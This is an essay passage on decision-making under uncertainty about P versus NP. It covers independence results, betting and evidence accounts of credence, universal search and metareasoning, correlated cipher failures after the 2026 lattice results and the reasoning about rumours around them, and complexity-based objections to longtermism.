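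Their theorem concerns a system called PA₁. It consists of Peano arithmetic and, as extra axioms, all true sentences of the form "for all x, C(x)", where Peano arithmetic can prove that some program always finishes checking C(x). If Goldbach's conjecture is true, for instance, it is an axiom of PA₁. Nobody could use PA₁ in practice, because no program can list its axioms. Ben-David and Halevi proved that

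PA₁ proves P ≠ NP if and only if R(i) < f(i) for all large i,

for some function f that Peano arithmetic can prove to have a value for every input.

One direction is easy to see. Given such an f, the sentence "for all large i, each of the first i programs makes a mistake on a formula of length at most f(i)" is true, and a program can check it for each i. The sentence is therefore an axiom of PA₁, and it implies P ≠ NP.

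Suppose that PA₁ cannot prove P ≠ NP. Then no such f bounds R, not even one built from the Ackermann function A, which grows extremely fast. So R(i) is at least A(A(i)) for infinitely many i. For each such i, one of the first i programs makes no mistake on any formula shorter than A(A(i)). We can then solve 3-SAT in about n^α(n) steps at every length n from A(i) up to A(A(i)) by running the first i programs side by side and checking the assignments they produce. Here α is the inverse of A, and α(n) is at most 4 for any input that would fit into the observable universe.

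This conclusion requires P ≠ NP to be unprovable in PA₁, a stronger assumption than unprovability in Peano arithmetic. Ben-David and Halevi connect the two assumptions by observing that the known independence proofs for Peano arithmetic also work for PA₁, except those that rely on self-reference or concern provability itself. Urquhart (2008), in *If "NP is not in P/poly" is barely true*, likewise knew of no other technique. A new technique might show that P ≠ NP is independent of Peano arithmetic without implying anything about fast algorithms.

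The conclusion also covers only infinitely many stretches of input lengths. 3-SAT could be hard between them, and the first useful stretch could begin at lengths nobody will ever reach. In addition, α cannot be just any slowly growing function. Aaronson cites a 1969 theorem by McCreight and Meyer, which gives a computable time bound barely above polynomial such that 3-SAT can be solved within that bound only if P = NP.

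If P = NP, PA₁ proves it, because its axioms then include the statement that a particular clocked program answers every formula correctly. Known methods could therefore show that P versus NP is independent only if P ≠ NP is true but 3-SAT is almost easy on those stretches. Someone who gives such an independence proof a 5 per cent chance must give at least a 5 per cent chance that these almost-polynomial algorithms exist. The 3-SAT algorithms claimed in October 2026 are far slower.

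### Tickets that never pay

On a betting account, a credence of 0.97 in P ≠ NP means that a person considers 97 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if P ≠ NP. If the question is independent of every system of axioms that people accept, nobody can establish whether the ticket has won. Real markets avoid this problem by paying on a different event. For example, Aaronson's 2003 survey directed readers to a market on whether someone would prove P ≠ NP by 2010.

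Suppose two people can buy one ticket that pays $1 if anyone ever proves P ≠ NP, and another that pays $1 if anyone ever proves P = NP. The prices of these tickets do not determine credences in P ≠ NP.

| | First bettor | Second bettor |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in P ≠ NP | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Chance of a proof if P ≠ NP | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Chance of a proof if P = NP | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Fair price of the ticket on a proof of P ≠ NP | 87.3 cents | 87.3 cents |
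| Fair price of the ticket on a proof of P = NP | 1.5 cents | 1.5 cents |

The second bettor thinks P = NP is more than three times as likely as the first does, but they agree on both prices. Refunding the stakes if no proof ever appears would not reveal their disagreement either, because both would then pay 87.3/88.8 of a dollar, or about 98 cents, for the ticket on P ≠ NP.

A defender of the betting account could reply that credences are meaningful only for questions that someone can settle. MacFie applies such a restriction by excluding statements that might be undecidable. But people cannot always tell which questions can be settled, because no program can decide which statements Peano arithmetic proves, as the forum post *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know* points out. The holder of a worthless ticket may therefore wait forever without learning that it is worthless. A logical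 inductor does give an undecidable sentence a limiting price between 0 and 1, but only because it values shares by what they would be worth in the worlds that the axioms leave open, not by what they actually pay.

On an account based on evidence, a credence in P ≠ NP measures how strongly the failed searches and near misses support it. This account does not need payouts, because the evidence can support P ≠ NP whether or not a proof exists. It also implies that the two bettors really disagree, and if they have the same evidence, at least one of them may be weighing it badly. But all their evidence comes from formulas of limited length, and some program handles all of those quickly even if P ≠ NP. To conclude anything about all lengths, they have to assume something about how patterns continue, and no future result is certain to correct a bad assumption.

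The third account concerns how a credence affects a person's choices. Aaronson notes in *Floating in Platonic heaven* that the truth of P = NP, unlike that of the continuum hypothesis, could have consequences for people even if they could never prove or disprove it. A program that finds cipher keys exposes the messages whether or not anyone can prove that it always works.

However, those consequences depend on facts that a finite computation could check. A person choosing a cipher wants to know whether a program short enough to write down can recover 256-bit keys within ten years on available machines. In principle, one could find out by running every program up to that size for the allotted time on every key, so the answer can be proved from the axioms even if P = NP can be neither proved nor disproved. Whether P = NP matters to this person only as evidence about such facts.

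Suppose both bettors think the chance of a practical attack is 20 per cent if P = NP and 1 per cent if P ≠ NP. The first bettor should then put the overall chance of an attack at 1.6 per cent, and the second at 2.9 per cent. They might reasonably pay different amounts for protection, and an attack would be evidence for the second bettor's view. If they agreed about every finite question of this kind, their remaining disagreement about P = NP would never affect what either of them did. On the evidence account, that disagreement is still real, which is right if P = NP is true or false whether or not it can be proved.

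## What should an agent do while the question is open?

If P = NP, Levin's universal search (1973), which runs all possible programs side by side, already finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time. It is far too slow to use, but people who have several candidate algorithms and cannot tell which will work can benefit from running just those side by side.

### Running every program at once

Universal search gives each program p a share 2^(−ℓ(p)) of the computing time, where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. A 3-bit program gets an eighth of the time, and a 10-bit program gets about a thousandth. The shares add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another.

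One way to do this is in rounds. In round k, we start every program of at most k bits afresh and give p 2^(k − ℓ(p)) steps, so the whole round takes at most 2ᵏ steps. Suppose that running p and checking its answer takes t steps. We then succeed at the latest in the first round where 2^(k − ℓ(p)) is at least t. Apart from some bookkeeping, all the rounds up to that point take fewer than

4 · 2^(ℓ(p)) · t

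steps. This bound holds for every program p that finds a satisfying assignment. If P = NP, one fixed program finds an assignment for every satisfiable formula in polynomial time. Its length does not depend on the formula, so 2^(ℓ(p)) is a constant, and universal search also takes polynomial time.

The constant makes the method useless. A 100-byte program has 800 bits, which gives a factor of 2⁸⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10²⁴⁰. If the program takes a millisecond, universal search is guaranteed to finish only within about 10²³⁸ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Trying every assignment has a better guarantee for any formula with up to 800 variables.

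On a formula with no satisfying assignment, this simple version never stops. Gasarch (2018) describes a stronger result of Levin's, in reply to people who expected a proof of P = NP that yields no algorithm. We can already write a program that, if P = NP, decides satisfiability in polynomial time for all but finitely many formulas, and the exceptions are all unsatisfiable. Gasarch also gives a version for factoring that has no exceptions, though he calls it "insane". Every whole number above 1 has a prime factorisation, and a program can check one by multiplying the factors and testing each for primality, so the search always ends with a correct answer. If factoring has a polynomial-time algorithm, this program runs in polynomial time.

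Dividing time between programs makes more sense when there are only a few of them. Suppose one solver takes a second on half of a company's formulas and 1,000 seconds on the rest, a second solver does the reverse, and nobody can tell the two kinds of formula apart. Using only one solver takes about 500 seconds per formula on average, while running both at half speed until one finishes always takes two seconds.

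The shares can also reflect credences. Suppose exactly one of two programs works, it needs t steps, and nobody knows t. Someone has credence 0.9 in the first program and 0.1 in the second. Splitting the time 90:10 takes 2t steps on average, and so does splitting it equally. The best fixed shares are proportional to the square roots of the credences, which here means 75 and 25 per cent:

0.9 · t/0.75 + 0.1 · t/0.25 = 1.6t.

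The unlikely program gets more than a tenth of the time because a small share would make the wait very long if that program turned out to be the right one.

### Proofs instead of checks, and problems with no best algorithm

Levin's method works only if we can check answers quickly. In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002), Marcus Hutter removed this requirement by searching for proofs. His method lists programs together with proofs that they solve the problem within certain time bounds. It spends most of its time running whichever listed program has the lowest bound for the current input x. For every program p that has such a proof, with time bound t_p(x), the method takes at most

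5 · t_p(x) + d_p · (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p

steps, where d_p and c_p do not depend on x. If the bound is easy to calculate, then on large enough inputs the method is only about five times slower than the bound for p. But c_p grows exponentially with the length of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 characters, or 8,000 bits, it is more than 10²⁴⁰⁰.

Hutter's method also ignores programs that work but have no proof of correctness, so it might not find satisfying assignments in polynomial time if P = NP is true but unprovable. Levin's method still would, because it checks each answer and needs no proof about the program.

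Some problems have no best algorithm. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that there is a yes-or-no problem for which, if a program solves it in t(x) steps on input x, another solves it in at most log₂ t(x) steps on all but finitely many inputs. The same is true of the second program, and so on without end. Hutter's method is itself a program for Blum's problem, so there are programs much faster than it. It fails to use them because they lack either a suitable proof or a time bound that is easy to calculate.

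Blum constructed his problem to have no best program. Anyone who had to solve it would have to settle for a program while knowing that a far better one existed, so they would need a rule for when to stop looking. Finding satisfying assignments is different, because universal search is already within a constant factor of every program that does it, if we include the time for checking.

### When is another year of searching worth its cost?

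Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed such a rule in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They treat a computation as an action whose benefit is that it may lead to a better choice afterwards. Its net value is

V = E[value of the choice made after the computation] − value of the best choice now − cost,

where E is the average over the possible results. The computation is worth doing if V is positive. If no possible result would change the choice, the first two terms cancel and only the cost is left.

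Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on a scheduling calculation. Its researchers have a credence of 0.1 that a practical algorithm ten times as fast exists. A year-long search would cost $200,000 and, if the algorithm exists, would have a 0.5 chance of finding it. Finding it would save the company $900,000 a year for the following five years, or $4.5 million in total. The search has a 0.05 chance of success, so its expected benefit is $225,000. V is therefore $25,000, and the company should search.

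If the first year's search fails, the credence that the algorithm exists falls to about 0.053, and the chance of finding it in the second year is about 0.026. The four remaining years of savings are worth $3.6 million, so the expected benefit of searching for a second year is about $95,000. The company should stop, even though the algorithm may still exist.

Knowing whether the algorithm exists would be valuable even without the algorithm itself. The researchers think there is a 90 per cent chance that it does not exist, and a lower bound proving this at the outset would save the company $200,000. Knowing the answer at the outset is therefore worth at least $180,000 to the company, and more if a positive answer would persuade it to continue after a failed first year.

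To keep their rule simple, Russell and Wefald often evaluate one computation at a time, as if the agent would act immediately afterwards. This fails when a search needs two years to produce anything. The first year alone cannot change the company's choice, so a company following the rule would not fund it, even though both years together might be well worth the money.

Estimating V also takes computation, and an agent could spend longer deciding whether to think than the thinking would take. Russell and Wefald propose using quick estimates based on how much similar computations have helped before. This works for a company with a record of past attempts to speed up its scheduling software, but it does not help much with P = NP, which has no comparable record.

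### Choosing a program instead of an answer

In Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass's *I Don't Want to Think About It Now* (2010), an agent chooses a program, and the agent's utility depends on both the program's output and the computation it uses. The agent may be unsure how long a program will run or how good its output will be.

Suppose someone pays an agent $10 for correctly answering whether a 3-SAT formula is satisfiable, charges it $10 for a wrong answer, and pays it $1 if it declines to answer. Half of the formulas are satisfiable, and nothing easy to compute distinguishes them from the rest. Guessing earns nothing on average, so it is better to decline and take the $1.

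Now suppose a solver can finish half of the formulas with $1 of computing each, but would need more than $100 for each of the others. A good program spends $1 on each formula and declines to answer if the solver hasn't finished by then. It gains $9 on half of the formulas and breaks even on the rest, for an average gain of $4.50. A program that always ran the solver to the end would never give a wrong answer, but it would lose more than $40 per formula on average.

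Halpern and Pass's framework deals with the difficulty Savage left open about bets on a remote digit of π. In it, a bettor who declines to compute the digit can be making the best choice, because the effort of computing is part of the outcome. Halpern and Pass also show that some apparent biases, such as keeping what one already has, can be reasonable when thinking again takes a lot of effort.

However, they do not count the work their agent must do to choose the best program. That choice may be harder than the original decision. In the solver example, it depends on what fraction of the formulas the solver finishes for $1, which someone could estimate by testing the solver on a sample. Nobody can sample the running times of algorithms that have not been invented, so a person whose choice depends on such an algorithm still needs a credence about it.

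### Two ciphers for one secret

Suppose a company wants to keep a document secret for twenty years. It can encrypt the document with one cipher, then encrypt the result with a second cipher and a separate key, so that an attacker has to break both. The company thinks each cipher has a 0.05 chance of failing in that time.

If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.05² = 0.0025. Now suppose 0.03 of each cipher's 0.05 comes from a shared cause, such as one mathematical discovery that would break both. To keep the total for each cipher at 0.05, each must also have a chance q of failing separately when the shared cause is absent, where 0.03 + 0.97q = 0.05. This gives q ≈ 0.021, so the chance that both fail is

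0.03 + 0.97 · q² ≈ 0.0304.

This is twelve times the figure for independent failures, although neither cipher is less secure on its own. The table also gives the expected loss that the second cipher prevents if the secret is worth $10 million.

| Chance of a shared failure | Correlation between failures | Chance that both fail | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0025 | $475,000 |
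| 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.0116 | $384,000 |
| 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.0304 | $196,000 |
| 0.045 | 0.90 | 0.0450 | $50,000 |

If the second cipher costs $100,000 to install and run, it is worth buying in the first three cases but not in the last. The company has the same credence in each cipher in every case, so the difference is due only to the correlation.

A third cipher with the same weakness would lower the chance of total failure only from 0.0304 to 0.0300. Replacing the second cipher with an unrelated one would help more, even if the replacement were less trustworthy. If the replacement had a 0.10 chance of failing, independently of the first, both would fail with probability 0.005.

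Shared weaknesses became a practical concern on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published theoretical results about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two of the new US standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signing documents, rely on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices with extra structure. An organisation that adopted the two standards therefore depended on a single mathematical assumption for both tasks. Anthropic said that the results had no practical consequences for current systems, as thezvi reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. It still considers both standards among the strongest available, but its long-term confidence in structured lattices has fallen.

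The Cryptography Incident Review Group, more than 20 cryptographers who gathered that weekend to assess the work, recommended combining ciphers with different mathematical foundations. They also asked for more standards based on other designs, even less efficient ones. Their advice fits the calculation above, in which an independent second cipher is worth adding even if it is slower or less trusted.

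Two layers of encryption can fail together even if they rely on different mathematical problems. A common combination pairs ML-KEM, which is based on lattices, with an older method based on elliptic curves. A new attack on lattices that runs on ordinary computers would leave the older method intact. But a large quantum computer would break the older method, and anyone who had one could also use any practical quantum attack on lattices. If there is a 0.3 chance of such a computer within twenty years, and a 0.05 chance of a practical quantum attack on ML-KEM given that the computer exists, both layers fail together with probability at least 0.015.

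A practical algorithm for 3-SAT would break nearly all ciphers, so combining them cannot reduce the risk below the chance of that discovery. The one-time pad is an exception because it uses a random key that is as long as the message and never reused, which makes every message of that length equally compatible with the encrypted text. An attacker with unlimited computing power would learn nothing more about the message, whether or not P = NP. But the sender and receiver have to exchange and store enormous keys in advance, so only a few very valuable secrets justify the trouble.

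Postponing the decision can leave long-lived secrets exposed. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the US National Security Agency said that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A company that replaces a weak cipher in 2030 protects the messages it sends afterwards, but not those that someone recorded in 2026. The review group's advice to build systems in which ciphers are easy to replace therefore helps only with future messages.

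Doubts about a new cipher do not justify keeping an old one that is worse. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* quotes the cryptographer Daniele Micciancio's warning that stopping the move to the new standards would leave companies with methods such as RSA, which need far fewer quantum resources to break. The company can decide by comparing ML-KEM with the alternatives it could use now, without knowing whether ML-KEM will last twenty years.

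### Evidence from silence

The company may also have to decide how to treat rumours. Infobae reports that on 25 November Aaronson wrote on his blog that he was virtually certain AI laboratories held unpublished results that would break some of the cryptography in use. He cited several reliable sources but had not seen the results, was much less confident about what they were, and warned that retelling might have distorted the details. He also said that the results he was nearly sure existed fell far short of the fast factoring method claimed in other rumours.

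As with the ciphers, the number of sources matters less than whether they can all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.1 that such results exist, and each source's report is five times more likely if the results exist than if they don't. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 125 and raise the credence to 0.93. If all three sources heard the story from the same person, the odds rise only fivefold and the credence reaches 0.36.

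Later events supported part of the claim. On 27 November Aaronson wrote that he had specific information that the laboratories would soon publish an important theoretical result that posed no imminent danger to deployed systems. Anthropic's lattice papers followed three days later. On 2 December a statement by US agencies confirmed that AI companies had made discoveries of this kind, though The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that the statement did not name the affected systems. According to thezvi, the warnings came from unpublished findings at both OpenAI and Anthropic that were separate from the lattice papers. By early December there was therefore good evidence that unpublished results existed, but nobody had publicly shown that any of them broke a deployed system in practice.

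Before any announcement, outsiders had only the companies' silence to go on. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.02 that a company can break a certain cipher in practice. If the company would certainly announce such a result within a month, a month of silence lowers the credence to zero. If it would keep the result secret with probability 0.9, the credence after a silent month is

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98) ≈ 0.018.

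In that case, which is the more realistic one for a practical break, the silence is almost worthless as evidence.

A record of publishing other results does little to change this. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) discusses two cryptanalysis results that Anthropic published on 28 July. They show that the company publishes some work of this kind, but not that it would immediately publish a dangerous result. thezvi quotes critics who complained that Anthropic had kept even the lattice results secret for weeks, so a few weeks of silence were weak evidence of what the company had found.

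The absence of an expected report can raise the credence that a cipher has been broken. Suppose a company regularly tests a cipher and publishes a report after 90 per cent of its failed attempts to break it, but after 10 per cent of its successful ones. A missing report is then nine times as likely after a success as after a failure, so a credence of 0.02 that the company has succeeded rises to about 0.16.

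The review group asked AI laboratories to share what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they put into each. If laboratories did this regularly, outsiders could treat a reported failure to break a cipher as evidence that it is sound, and a missing report as a warning, but at present they can rarely do either.

A change in credence matters only if it would change some decision. Suppose the company could replace the cipher a year early at an extra cost of $50,000, and a break during that year would cost it $2 million. It should replace the cipher early if its credence in a break that year is above 0.025. A month of ordinary silence would leave the credence at 0.018, too low to justify the expense, but a missing report would raise it enough. If the company already planned to replace the cipher this month, neither observation would change its decision.

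### Can anyone compute what longtermism recommends?

In the cipher examples, the agent could at least calculate the best choice from its credences. According to one argument against longtermism, the view that protecting the far future should be among our main priorities, this is not generally possible. The argument assumes that we should make sacrifices to prevent a catastrophe that has any positive probability and would be bad enough, but not one that has zero probability, however bad it would be. People can follow both principles only if they can tell zero probabilities from positive ones.

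The argument represents a person's beliefs as a belief network, a diagram in which arrows connect claims and the probability of each claim depends only on the claims whose arrows point to it. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that deciding whether a claim in such a network has positive probability is NP-hard.

We can see why by translating a 3-SAT formula into a network. Each variable becomes a fair coin. Each clause becomes a claim that is true exactly when the coins satisfy it, and a final claim is true exactly when every clause is. With n variables, the probability of the final claim is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ, so it is positive exactly when the formula can be satisfied. So if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time program can tell zero from positive probabilities in every network.

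Another step in the argument is that nobody can tell from a network's shape which claims describe catastrophes, so a catastrophe may be one of the hard claims. The argument's conclusion is that longtermism may be unable to guide action, because no efficient procedure can work out its recommendations in general.

One reply is that people don't need a procedure that works for every network, because they only have to assess a few particular dangers and can use simplified models with few connections, for which the calculations are easy. The argument's proponent accepts this for climate change, where data support the models and the models clearly give disaster a positive probability, but denies it for a catastrophe caused by AI, because there is no comparable model and a simple network drawn up without evidence would give no justified estimate. This complaint about the evidence is fair, but it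 would be just as fair if P = NP, since a fast algorithm would not give anyone a reason to trust the model.

Another reply is to ignore probabilities below some threshold ε, on the grounds that there is a limit to how bad a catastrophe can be and every precaution costs something. This does not make the exact problem easier. We can add a claim to the network that is true if either the final claim is true or a separate coin with probability ε lands heads. With N satisfying assignments, the new claim has probability

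ε + (1 − ε) · N/2ⁿ,

which is above ε exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

The same formula shows why this hardness rarely matters for a decision. If a formula with 100 variables has one satisfying assignment, the new claim's probability exceeds ε by less than 10⁻³⁰, so someone who gets the comparison wrong still chooses almost as well. In the original problem, a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ justifies spending a dollar only to prevent a loss of more than 10³⁰ dollars, which is about 10¹⁶ years of the world's current output. Some longtermists think the future could contain more than 10³⁰ lives, so the argument has some force against anyone who multiplies such numbers by every probability above zero, but much less against longtermists who care about risks of one in a thousand.

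For risks of that size, people can approximate the probability by simulating the network, flipping its coins many times and counting how often the catastrophe occurs. The proponent replies that precision takes many runs, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error. If estimating to within 0.05 takes a minute, estimating to within 0.0001 takes about 174 days. This is right for estimating probabilities in general, but distinguishing a probability of zero from one of at least 0.0001 takes far fewer runs, because a single occurrence shows that the probability isn't zero. At the same speed and level of confidence, that would take less than an hour.

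Simulation becomes much harder after people have made observations, because they then want the probability of a catastrophe given what they have seen and must discard every run that does not match. If the observations have a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ in the model, people need about 10³⁰ runs for each match. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating such conditional probabilities is NP-hard in general. In 1997 they gave an efficient method for networks whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. The network built from a 3-SAT formula does not qualify, because the coins determine with certainty whether each clause is true. A model of a messy real-world process may well qualify, but people would have to examine the model to know.

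A person who cannot tell whether a probability is zero could still give the catastrophe a small positive credence. This credence may contradict the person's other beliefs, as in the objection to acting on a logical inductor's prices, but a reasoner with limited time cannot avoid all such contradictions. Halpern and Pass's standard is more useful here. Under it, the best procedure is the feasible one that gives the best results on average, after accounting for the computation it uses, even if it is sometimes wrong.

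Requiring a general and efficient procedure would also rule out far more than longtermism. A hospital planning for next winter, or a family choosing where to live, can describe its beliefs with a belief network, and exact inference in that network can be just as hard. People still rely on short-term planning. They use rough models, compare a few options, and correct their mistakes. Corrections are rarer in planning for the distant future, which is a better reason for caution about longtermist advice than the complexity of inference.

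The proponent recommends helping people who are in danger now, and putting less effort into forecasts and more into models that fit the data and are easy to calculate with. The advice about models is sensible for a process that already produces data. A model of an event that has never happened also depends on someone's judgement about what to include, so forecasts cannot be avoided altogether. The proponent's own argument relies on a forecast, since it assumes that P ≠ NP, and its main support for that assumption is expert opinion.
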